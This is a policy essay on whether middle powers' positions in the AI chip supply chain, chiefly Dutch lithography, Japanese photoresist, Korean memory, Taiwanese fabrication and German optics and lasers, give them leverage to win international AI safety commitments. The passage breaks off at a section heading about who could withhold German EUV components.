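# Semiconductor Ties of Middle Powers and Their Effect on International AI Safety Coordination

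## Chips, compute and AI safety agreements: the background

In semiconductor agreements, governments promise one another investment, supplies or market access in the chip industry. Many states other than the United States and China now sign them, and some have also joined Pax Silica, the US-led declaration of December 2025 on AI and semiconductor supply chains. Some of these chips are used to train and run the most powerful AI systems. Since 2023, governments have been trying to agree on how companies should test, secure and limit those systems, which raises the question of whether each new chip deal helps states agree on AI safety, hinders them or makes no difference.

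A middle power's semiconductor ties could help international coordination on AI safety, hinder it or have little effect. A country that supplies something the AI industry cannot do without may be able to ask for safety commitments in return. But a chip deal can also bring data centres, factories and trained engineers to a country that had few of them, which adds another government that must accept any limits and keep to them. Many other deals concern ordinary chips for cars and machines and probably have little bearing on AI safety. Much depends on the country's role in making AI chips.

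### From design to data centre

The chips that matter most are AI accelerators, processors specialised for AI calculations, of which Nvidia's data-centre chips are the best known. No country makes accelerators on its own. People in the field call the processing power these chips supply "compute" and measure it in operations or by the number of chips.

The United States leads in chip design. Engineers at Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom lay out circuits with specialised software, most of which comes from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens EDA, part of the German group Siemens. The United States accounts for 51% of the world's chip design and 68% of its design tools and reusable circuit blocks, according to *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025), published by the trade publication Evertiq.

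A factory then has to print the design onto silicon, and the finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival would need a long time to catch up. American companies lead in chipmaking equipment as a whole, with 47% of the market, according to Evertiq.

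Japan leads in materials, chiefly silicon wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which the chip pattern is printed. The figures are uncertain. An unsigned market analysis, closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), puts Japan's share of photoresists at more than 90%, while Evertiq says East Asia as a whole leads. Earlier in the supply chain, China dominates some raw materials. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, the economist Akimitsu reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

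Many countries have plants for mature chips, the older kind with larger features used in cars and machines. AI accelerators need leading-edge fabrication, and Taiwan has 92% of it, nearly all at one company, TSMC. They also need memory that can feed them data fast enough. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Its two producers, SK Hynix and Samsung, took 50% and 33% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). The American company Micron had the rest.

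Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit by setting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Taiwan leads here too, with TSMC doing about 90% of this work for accelerators. Finished units go onto boards, which go into server racks. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta lead in servers, but their factories are spread across countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) mentions Mexico, which is close to American data centres.

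The racks end up in data centres, where the United States leads by a wide margin in computing power. In July 2026, a scientific panel that advises the UN on AI estimated that the country has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

Economists measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Akimitsu's scores are 1,410 for cloud computing, 2,030 for design software, 4,174 for HBM, 8,100 for advanced packaging and about 10,000 for EUV machines.

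Counting countries instead of companies can change the result considerably. The HBM shares for the second quarter of 2026 give 50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913, down from 4,246 a quarter earlier, because Samsung had caught up somewhat with SK Hynix. Counting the two Korean firms as one supplier instead raises the score from 6,682 to 7,213 over the same period. Competition between the companies increased, but so did South Korea's share of the market. The country figure is more relevant to what states can do.

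The scarce step in chip production also changes over time. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traces what the four leading American chip designers bought in 2024 and 2025. Packaging held them up in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Leading-edge fabrication was less of a problem because the four used only about 11% of world capacity and could outbid other customers for more. So a country's product can hold up the whole industry one year and be fairly easy to get the next.

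### Why chips became a tool of governance

Compute governance means steering who can build or run powerful AI, and how, through control or knowledge of the chips it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They describe AI systems as the product of data, algorithms and compute, combined by skilled people. Compute is important because more of it tends to produce more capable systems, and the amount that developers used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months. Four properties also make compute easier to govern than the other inputs.

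Chips are detectable because training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) takes thousands of them in large data centres that draw a great deal of power. They are excludable because a government can stop a shipment of hardware, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, only a few firms supply them. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate no other ingredient of AI high on any of them.

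Those who favor regulating AI training, and not just how people use the finished models, argue that a trained model is easy to copy or steal and can run on a fairly small number of chips, so no regulator could find every copy. A large training run is much easier to detect.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" distinguishes three uses of compute in governing AI. Visibility means seeing who has compute and what they do with it. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An international registry of chips would also provide visibility. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, whether by subsidising access for universities or by refusing it through export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send listed goods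 or knowledge abroad. Enforcement means using chips to make sure rules are followed. Hardware could limit how many chips connect to one another, or several parties could each hold a veto over a risky training run.

Governments have used compute policy mainly to allocate compute. Of the four existing policies that Sastry and colleagues describe, domestic chip investment, subsidised access and export controls all concern who gets compute, and only the reporting threshold was meant to give governments visibility into AI development. Chip agreements also seem to be mainly about who gets what. A safety agreement would need at least visibility, because states rarely accept limits on themselves without some way to check on the others.

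Designs for such an agreement rely heavily on monitoring the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify an international AI agreement, describes a scheme that tracks every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a controlled facility, with any transfer outside the system presumed forbidden. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests starting by monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing, server assembly and EUV machines. Most of these sites are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Inspectors would need those governments' consent as well as Washington's, which is probably the best reason to think that countries outside the two AI superpowers could matter to a safety agreement.

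The same proposal identifies a particular danger in chip deals, which is that a state could join, build up an AI chip industry and then withdraw, with its factories still able to make chips for years.

Critics doubt that compute will remain such a good basis for regulating AI. The policy researcher Ball (2025) estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400% a year. With cheaper hardware as well, an expensive capability costs roughly a tenth as much within twelve months. He also points out that many compute thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run.

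Sastry and colleagues concede much of this, and add that controls give the countries they target a reason to build their own chips, as China is already doing. Even Ball, however, expects dangerous new capabilities to appear first at the frontier, where the large clusters are. If he is right, monitoring those clusters gives governments some warning, though perhaps only a year or so, before the capabilities reach smaller developers.

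### Middle powers and small states

"Middle power" usually means a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), and writers on AI use narrower ones. The British policy institute Chatham House means countries that cannot compete with the two leaders in AI but still aim to influence its development and governance. Schwab and colleagues mean countries that host no developer of frontier models but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives them some say in how others use AI. Their definition includes Kenya and Nigeria. France and Canada are borderline cases, since their companies Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models somewhat below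 the frontier.

Germany fits all of these definitions, but Lithuania fits them badly because it has fewer than three million people and has much of its say over AI rules through the European Union. Taiwan is also hard to classify, since most governments do not recognise it as a state, yet it leads more steps of the chip supply chain than any middle power. These cases are relevant partly because a chip industry can give a country more standing than its size would. Chatham House lists semiconductor manufacturing among the capabilities that can raise a middle power's global status.

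It is uncertain whether middle powers can use their semiconductor ties to improve AI safety. The researcher Anton Leicht, whose view Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that middle powers cannot bind frontier developers abroad and should focus on how AI is used at home. His objection is to regulating developers from a distance, whereas withholding a component could succeed or fail for different reasons.

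### Safety coordination and what it binds

Government summits on AI safety began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South. The emphasis shifted over the series, from an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to an "AI Action Summit" in Paris and an "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi.

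The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a group of government institutes that test AI systems. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. Taiwan is not a member and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU, though both are among the places that matter most for tracking chips.

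The UN also started a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Participants in Barbados also wanted shared regional pools of AI processors for poorer countries. Many governments evidently want both safety rules and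 more compute, and a chip deal offers them the compute.

None of these efforts is binding. The summits ended in declarations and voluntary pledges, the network gives advice, and the Global Dialogue was never meant to produce a treaty, as Gulf Daily News noted when the dialogue opened. Guterres made a request, and he leaves office at the end of December. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not set up a testing regime for frontier models.

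National law is not much firmer. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A chip agreement with even one enforceable safety term would therefore go further than the summits have.

### Five steps for judging an agreement

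A reader assessing a particular agreement can work through it in order. Germany, Lithuania and Vietnam enter the chip supply chain at very different points, so they are good cases for trying the method.

1. Measure the country's place in the supply chain. What counts is leverage, the ability to change another state's conduct by granting or withholding something it cannot soon replace.
2. Read what the agreement commits the country to, and keep promises about how powerful AI is tested, secured, reported on or limited apart from promises about trade and investment.
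3. Estimate capability diffusion: how far the deal spreads the means to build or run powerful AI to more states and firms.
4. See which safety conditions the parties could attach to the chips or the investment, and who would check them.
5. Test whether pressure would work, by looking at what happened when states tried it.

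## How to tell whether a place in the supply chain gives leverage

A country's market share isn't enough to show that it has leverage over the chip industry, though it is the evidence people usually cite. The reasons come from work on trade and power that is much older than AI.

Trade benefits both countries, but one would usually suffer more if it stopped, which gives the other power over it. The economist Albert Hirschman called this the "influence effect" in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which he wrote with Nazi Germany's trade policy in mind. The size of the effect depends largely on how long and painful the more dependent country's search for other partners would be. Trade also has a "supply effect", because a state can use imports to build up stocks and can shift its buying to partners it trusts. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in an essay on interest.co.nz,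 sees the supply effect in today's stockpiles of rare earths and in the push for self-sufficiency in chips. Each month of stock that a buyer builds up reduces the seller's influence.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. Its main example is SWIFT, the messaging service near Brussels through which about 11,000 banks and other institutions send payment instructions. The more banks joined, the harder it became for any of them to leave. A state that has legal power over a hub like this, and domestic laws that let it use that power, can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT. Washington could also watch internet traffic, but it had no legal means of cutting other countries off.

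Farrell and Newman doubt that many states can gain this kind of leverage. They name the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China as those that can, and say that others may still be able to cause disruption. Their argument also excludes commodities with many suppliers, which probably include many mature chips.

### Five questions

For a country in the chip supply chain, the theory comes down to five questions:

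1. What share of world supply does the country hold?
2. How long would a substitute take?
3. Can its government legally stop the export, or does Washington decide?
4. What would stopping cost the country itself?
5. Is the firm's work still in the country?

The Netherlands is the best test case because no middle power has a stronger position at a single step of the supply chain. *Challenges to Chokepoints* provides much of the evidence. Its author, who signs only as Dylan, used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute and interviewed former senior officials from Washington and The Hague.

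**Share.** ASML is still the only maker of EUV machines and builds about 70 a year. In deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion, an older technique that prints coarser patterns, its only competitor is Nikon of Japan. ASML cannot meet demand for its machines. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports record sales of €11.7 billion and net income of €4.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Both increases together would raise capacity by 69%, but ASML still expects to fall short of demand in both years, according to *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (Euronews, 2026).

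Leverage should be judged by a country's share of the right product. China produces more raw silicon than any other country, but Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon China used, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026). A table of raw silicon output would not show this dependence.

A place in the supply chain gives more leverage if rivals would need a long time to copy it. To match ASML's EUV lithography machines, a rival would have to repeat a very long engineering effort that also depended on luck. In the 1990s Intel paid for American research on EUV after Congress cut the funding. ASML joined the effort, then bought the leading American lithography company along with its licence. In ASML's machines, a laser hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000°C so that they emit EUV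 light. The light source alone has more than 450,000 parts, and two German firms supply the mirrors (Zeiss) and the laser (Trumpf). Canon has worked for years on an alternative that stamps the pattern onto the silicon, but the stamps wear out.

**Law.** The Dutch government can stop an ASML shipment by refusing an export licence, but the US government can often block it too. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) lets the US Commerce Department control goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software. A related rule covers foreign products whose American content exceeds a threshold. In October 2023 the US set that threshold at zero for some DUV machines bound for advanced chip production, so any American content put the sale under American law. In December 2024 it used the FDPR to control ASML machines re-exported from third countries. The think tank ORF Middle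 East calls this power a "regulatory veto" over Dutch exports.

Washington can use the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) to block a sale, but not to make the Dutch company ASML ship anything. So the Netherlands could refuse to supply an American chipmaker, at some risk, but it could hardly supply a Chinese one against Washington's wishes.

Suppose the Dutch government wanted to offer China EUV machines if China committed to letting outsiders test its most powerful AI models. The United States could veto the offer. The Dutch have also already used their strongest threat against China, withholding the machines, because export controls have kept them out of the country since 2019.

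Leverage depends partly on how much using it would hurt the country itself. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so halting its exports would hurt many firms besides ASML. It would also invite retaliation, possibly in areas unrelated to chips, such as finance or defence.

**Location.** A government has the most control over work done on its own territory. ASML assembles its machines in Veldhoven, but its subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, another subsidiary makes inspection tools in San Jose, and its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. ASML owns all of these, but American law governs them. The Dutch government, worried about losing more of the company, has started Project Beethoven, a €2.51 billion programme to keep ASML from expanding abroad. As a British example of what can go wrong, Chatham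 House cites Google's 2014 purchase of the AI company DeepMind for more than $500 million. People at the time took the sale as a compliment to British AI, but Chatham House now counts it as a major strategic loss.

### The harm window

A rough calculation helps to compare how much a supply cutoff would hurt the buyer and the supplier. The buyer's harm window is the time it needs to qualify a substitute, minus the time its stock will last. Qualifying a substitute means testing it on a working production line until it performs as well as the old product. If the stock lasts longer than qualification takes, the harm window is zero, but the supplier still loses money from the first day.

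The numbers below are illustrative. The qualification times, the stocks and the chemical maker's losses are assumptions, while ASML's monthly loss is an approximation from published figures. ASML (2025) reported €3.6 billion of EUV orders for the third quarter of 2025, or €1.2 billion a month. It expects its EUV business to grow by more than 45% in 2026, according to *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. If orders are a fair guide to sales, EUV sales are now about €1.7 billion a month.

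| | EUV machines (ASML only) | A chip chemical with several suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to qualify a substitute | 60 months | 9 months |
| Buyer's stock | 6 months | 3 months |
| Harm window | 60 − 6 = 54 months | 9 − 3 = 6 months |
| Supplier's loss per month | €1.7 billion | €50 million |
| Supplier's loss by the time it has caused six months of harm | 12 × €1.7 billion = €20.4 billion | 9 × €50 million = €450 million |

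A Dutch embargo would do harm for far longer. After nine months, the chemical's buyers would have a new supplier and the embargo would no longer hurt them, while buyers of EUV machines would still have to wait more than four years. If both groups added six months of stock, the chemical maker's harm window would fall to zero, but ASML's would fall only to 48 months.

An embargo would also do more lasting harm to the chemical maker than to ASML. ASML's customers would have no other supplier, so if it kept building machines and stored them, it could probably sell most of them later, and the €20.4 billion would be mostly delayed rather than lost. The chemical maker's customers would have approved a rival, and some would never come back.

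Even so, the Netherlands has less leverage than the 54 months suggest. Hardly any government would let its largest technology company go a year without EUV sales, and the buyers know it. Washington could also respond by cutting off American parts, which might stop the rest of ASML's business. ASML's total sales are about €3.9 billion a month at the third-quarter 2026 rate.

The cheap chemical's one advantage is that causing six months of harm costs its maker €450 million, while the plants that run out of it could lose output worth many times that. The best product to withhold is therefore a cheap one that nobody can replace quickly. Few products fit, but Japanese photoresist comes fairly close.

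### Machines, memory and resist

Leverage also depends on what kind of product a country withholds. Lithography machines keep working for years, so if ASML stopped deliveries tomorrow, TSMC and Samsung would go on printing chips with the machines they have. The damage would show up later, in plants that opened late or didn't open. Customers already talk to ASML about machines for 2029 and 2030, so a refusal today would mostly affect chips several years away.

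Photoresist and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are different because factories use them up. Each wafer needs fresh resist, and each AI accelerator needs its own HBM. If resist shipments stopped, an existing chip plant would have to stop once its stock ran out. Without HBM, the plant could still make processors, but packaging lines couldn't turn them into finished accelerators.

Something like this happened with ordinary chips in 2021, when car factories that couldn't get them shut their lines and sent workers home. The US Commerce Department estimated that the shortage cost the American economy $240 billion that year, according to *When the chips are down* (Marijan, Pullen and colleagues, 2024). The shortage arose without an embargo, because demand had jumped during the pandemic and supply couldn't keep up.

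Servicing gives ASML a faster source of leverage than machine deliveries. It sold €3.29 billion of servicing and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026. Its engineers work in customers' plants, and some repairs take skills that people learn only by doing them. If those engineers left, existing plants would probably start losing output well before a shortage of machines affected any new plant. Withdrawing them would be much more aggressive than delaying a delivery, and the retaliation would presumably be harsher.

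None of these measures affects accelerators already in data centres, so a company can keep training models on the chips it has, whatever the Dutch, South Korean or Japanese government decides. Supply chain leverage influences how fast computing power grows, so a safety commitment won this way would have to concern future capacity more than present systems.

### Chokepoints shrink when governments use them

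The harm window can shrink, because buyers who have experienced or expect a cut-off start work on a substitute. Farrell and Newman recount that Britain controlled most of the world's submarine telegraph cables before the First World War, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

The best-known recent case in chips is China's lithography programme. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine, which many people had thought it could not do. ORF Middle East, which cites the report, says the machine is not yet commercially viable, and ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines. ORF Middle East sees the prototype as a sign that pressure may speed up the industry it is meant to hold back.

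It's hard to know how much the controls contributed to China's lithography effort. China wanted its own chip industry before 2019 and would have spent money on lithography anyway. But a government that can buy the best machine has much less reason to fund a worse one, so the controls very likely increased the effort. They also gained time. More than six years after the controls began, China had a prototype but no commercial machine, which suggests that the 60 months I assumed for a substitute in my illustration is, if anything, too short.

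Chinese firms have also looked for ways to avoid relying on the machines. One is to join several smaller, cheaper chips, called chiplets, into a single powerful unit. Marijan and colleagues report that Chinese investment in assembling chiplets rose from $1.7 billion in 2018 to $3.3 billion in 2021. Huawei applied for 30 chiplet patents in 2017 and 900 in 2022.

Leverage can shrink further when a step is easier for other countries to reproduce. After Japan restricted exports of some chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers to rely less on Japan, as Liu describes. Some American officials Dylan interviewed similarly worried that if Washington used the FDPR too freely, allies would design American parts out of their products and the rule would cover fewer products.

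### South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

Three other places have positions that come close to the Dutch one. The table answers the five questions for each of them. The market shares come from the supply chain survey above, and the other entries are judgements.

| | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main products | High-bandwidth memory | Photoresist, silicon wafers, chipmaking equipment | Leading-edge fabrication, advanced packaging |
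| Share of world supply | About 83% of HBM revenue | More than 90% of photoresist, by one estimate; behind the United States in equipment | 92% of leading-edge fabrication; about 90% of packaging for accelerators |
| Time for a substitute | Probably years, since Micron is the only other maker | Long for the finest resist, shorter for ordinary chemicals | Years, with Samsung the nearest alternative |
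| Who can stop exports | Seoul; Washington too, where American technology is involved | Tokyo; Washington too, where American technology is involved | Taipei; Washington too, where American technology is involved |
| Cost of stopping | High | Low for resist, higher for equipment | Very high, since it exports most of what it makes |
| Is the work at home? | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly, though TSMC is also building in Arizona |
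| What stops first | Assembly of new accelerators | Existing chip plants, if resist runs out | Supply of new accelerators |

Taiwan has the strongest position in theory but would find it the hardest to use. It consumes few of the chips it makes, so an embargo on chip exports would cut off its main source of income. The embargo would also anger the governments whose help Taiwan would want in a conflict with China.

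South Korea's position is strong at the moment because memory is scarce, but Epoch AI forecasts that the shortage will last only through 2027. Japan's position may be the most underrated. Its resist makers, chiefly JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, are separate companies, so a buyer who fell out with one could go to another. But they all answer to the same government, and if Tokyo stopped them all from supplying a buyer, that buyer could not switch between them.

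An accelerator needs Dutch machines, Japanese resist, Taiwanese fabrication and, in most cases, Korean memory. Each of the four governments could hold up production, and together they could do so for much longer than any buyer's stock would last. Farrell and Newman note that states that share control of a network's hubs have to coordinate before they can use them. The four currently differ in their worries about China and their ties to the United States, so a joint demand for safety commitments seems unlikely soon.

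### Specialising in one step, and the case against it

Some policy writers treat the Dutch example as a model for other countries. Chatham House lists specialisation as one of four routes for middle powers that want some control over their AI future. A government taking this route would audit its industries for niches that could give it influence abroad and concentrate its money on one or two of them. It would block foreign takeovers of the firms that matter, and trade what they make for guaranteed access to advanced models or computing power. Chatham House admits that nobody knows which firms will hold a position like ASML's in the 2030s.

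Leicht proposed a similar roadmap in 2025. He thinks middle powers should not try to build frontier models and should buy only enough computing power to run essential systems at home. Instead, they should look for a non-AI part of their economy that limits how much the AI powers can gain from AI. Candidates include the compute supply chain, robotics, industrial data and manufacturing capacity.

Leicht reasons that AI multiplies what an economy can already do. If the United States has a slightly better model than China but much less industry, it gains a lot from an ally with many factories. He wants middle powers to make their deals early because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important. He raises the objection that AI will help the United States and China build these industries themselves, and replies that countries still specialise even when one of them is better at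 everything, especially if the leaders are busy racing each other.

In both plans, the country uses its leverage to get access to models, chips and military protection, without seeking safety commitments. A government that followed this advice could get a good deal but have no leverage left to negotiate over safety, unless it negotiated safety as part of the same deal.

Dylan doubts that the leverage exists. The essay treats ASML as the most favourable test, since a chokepoint that gives no leverage there would probably give none elsewhere. It examines the talks of 2022 to 2024, when Washington pressed the Dutch to restrict DUV sales to China. The former American officials recognised ASML's importance, but none cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back the FDPR, which one official called a "pistol on the table". They held it back mainly because the Biden administration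 valued its alliances.

Dylan attributes this to ASML's deep reliance on American technology, from the licence for EUV to the software engineers use to design the chips inside its machines. Dylan draws three conditions for real leverage from this. The other side must be unable to replace the product easily and must lose more than the middle power does, and the middle power must be able to survive retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands easily meets the first condition, but it is doubtful that it meets the second, and it probably fails the third.

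This is good evidence that ASML gave the Dutch little protection against American pressure. It is weaker evidence on the question that matters for AI safety, which is whether a supplier could win a modest concession, such as an inspection right, that would be a small sacrifice for the United States. The talks concerned DUV machines, which Nikon also makes, and the Dutch were trying to keep selling to China and never threatened to withhold anything from American firms. ASML's machines have also become scarcer since then. Dylan expects them to become a key bottleneck as demand for compute grows, which should make losing them more harmful.

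The panopticon effect may suit the Netherlands better than the chokepoint. ASML sells a small number of very large machines and keeps engineers beside them, so it must know where they are and have some idea of how heavily customers use them. Most proposals for checking an international AI agreement would need that kind of information. The Dutch government could provide this information without blocking any shipments, so it wouldn't need to outlast another country in a trade dispute. It would still need a legal basis for collecting the data, and chipmakers would have to accept that a supplier was reporting on them.

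## Germany: strong suppliers and a plant for mature chips

ASML depends on two German companies, the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf. Berlin's largest chip subsidies, however, have gone to foreign manufacturers willing to build factories in Germany. These factories might make German industry less vulnerable to shortages, but almost all of Germany's bargaining power comes from Zeiss and Trumpf, which were strong long before the government started trying to attract TSMC and Intel.

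### The plant in Dresden

TSMC announced in August 2023 that it would build a factory in Dresden, where Infineon, Bosch and GlobalFoundries already made chips. TSMC owns 70% of the joint company, ESMC, and Infineon, Bosch and the Dutch firm NXP own 10% each. The plant costs more than €10 billion. The German government is paying €5 billion of that, or about €2.5 million for each of the roughly 2,000 planned jobs.

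Construction began in August 2024, the month the European Commission approved the subsidy. At the time, ESMC planned to start production by the end of 2027 and reach full output of 40,000 silicon wafers a month in 2029.

The Dresden plant will make chips on 28/22-nanometre and 16/12-nanometre processes. These numbers no longer measure any part of the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer process. Nvidia's recent accelerators use TSMC's 4- and 3-nanometre processes, which are several generations newer.

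The three European partners will also be among the plant's main customers. They sell chips that control brakes and engines, process radar signals and run factory equipment. A shortage of such chips would hit Germany hard, and Berlin sees the plant mostly as protection against one. In *Halbleiter-Lieferketten sicher machen*, Medunić (2026) names the car, machinery and defence industries as the most exposed and wants the government to set up a system for identifying trustworthy chip suppliers.

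The Dresden plant adds very little to the world's chip capacity. The industry association SEMI forecast in 2023 that factories worldwide would be able to process 9.6 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026. Dresden's 40,000 a month would be about 0.4% of that.

The plant could make AI chips. Nvidia made the V100, its best accelerator of 2017, on TSMC's 12-nanometre process. But the V100 performs about 125 trillion operations a second, while Nvidia's B200, from 2024, performs about 2,500 trillion at the same precision. Matching one B200 would take twenty V100s, which would draw about 6,000 watts instead of 1,000 and use eighty stacks of high-bandwidth memory (older, smaller ones) instead of eight. Germany has no maker of that memory. A developer who could buy newer chips would have no reason to use chips like the V100, though a country cut off from newer ones might.

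The American export rules of October 2022 treat logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation and below as advanced, so part of Dresden's output falls in the restricted category. The plant's equipment could also become more relevant to AI if Germany added the later steps of production. The government's microelectronics strategy, in the version before the Bundestag, offers incentives for advanced packaging and for making chips at generations down to a few nanometres. If Germany developed either, the estimate of how much the Dresden cluster adds to AI capability would have to change.

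In return for the €5 billion, ESMC agreed with Berlin and Brussels to put European orders first in a supply crisis, reserve some capacity for smaller firms and share unexpectedly high profits with the German state. None of these conditions concerns AI safety, and it's hard to think of a useful safety condition for a plant that makes car chips. But they show that a government paying half the cost of a factory can ask for promises about how the owner runs it.

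### The plant that Intel cancelled

Intel's planned site in Magdeburg, about 200 kilometres from Dresden, would have been a better occasion to ask for safety conditions. In March 2022 Intel announced two factories there for its most advanced chips. By June 2023 the planned cost had risen from €17 billion to €30 billion and the promised subsidy from €6.8 billion to €9.9 billion. The project would have been the largest foreign investment in Germany since the Second World War.

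But Intel was losing money and had not found enough outside customers for its factories. It postponed the project by two years in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, when its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff that the company had invested too much too early, without enough demand. Intel never received the subsidy.

Germany would have gained leading-edge production, which Europe mostly lacks. The EU's proposal for its first Chips Act, a law to support the industry, said that Europe mainly made chips of 22 nanometres and above and had no capacity at 7 nanometres or below. Intel has since opened a more advanced plant in Ireland.

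Even if Intel had built the Magdeburg plant, Berlin's leverage would have been limited. Intel is an American company using American technology, so Washington would have had more say over its exports than Berlin. The negotiations had also shown that Germany needed Intel more than Intel needed Germany, since Intel obtained another €3.1 billion after costs rose and then dropped the project anyway.

In 2026 the European Commission approved €659 million of German aid for four more facilities in the chip supply chain, as Elektroniknet's *Deutsche Beihilfe für Halbleiteraktivitäten genehmigt* reports. The Commission has also proposed a second Chips Act, which Saxony's government welcomed on the day it came out. Its aims include European capacity for the most modern chips and more demand for chips made in Europe, according to Sächsische Staatskanzlei's *Europäische Halbleiterindustrie* (2026). In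 Sächsisches Staatsministerium für Wirtschaft's *Wirtschaftsminister Panter begrüßt Pläne für einen europäischen Chips Act 2.0* (2026), Saxony's economy minister, Dirk Panter, was pleased that the plan would cover more of the supply chain and industrial uses. Both statements are about industry and investment, which is unsurprising because Saxony's economy depends on chip factories.

### Mirrors and lasers

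Zeiss makes the mirrors that guide light through ASML's EUV machines. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use only mirrors, instead of the lenses used in ordinary lithography. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light that hits it, using dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, each a few nanometres thick. Zeiss polishes the mirrors so smoothly that, by its own comparison, one enlarged to the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a tenth of a millimetre.

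Small differences in mirror quality matter a great deal because the light reflects about eleven times on its way to the wafer. If each surface reflects 70% of the light, about 2% (0.70¹¹) arrives. If a rival's mirrors reflected 65%, about 0.9% (0.65¹¹) would arrive, and its machine would print chips less than half as fast unless it had a stronger light source.

Trumpf makes the laser that produces the light. A chain of amplifiers strengthens a weak infrared pulse more than 10,000-fold. One pulse flattens each droplet of tin, and a stronger one turns it into the plasma that gives off the light. About 98% of that light never reaches the wafer, so the laser has to be extremely powerful. It also has to keep hitting the droplets for months on end.

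No other company supplies the mirrors or the laser for a commercial EUV machine. Nikon built experimental EUV machines with its own mirrors in the 2000s and then gave up. Another Japanese firm, Gigaphoton, developed a light source with amplifiers from Mitsubishi Electric, but it never went into commercial production. According to Reuters, China's prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because its builders have struggled to get optics like those of Zeiss. Developing a substitute would probably take many years, perhaps longer for the mirrors, since at least one Japanese company has relevant experience with the laser.

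Both companies do this work in Germany, and foreign buyers would find them hard to acquire because a foundation owns Zeiss and a family owns Trumpf. ASML holds 24.9% of Zeiss's semiconductor subsidiary, though, which ties those two firms closely.

### Who could withhold them

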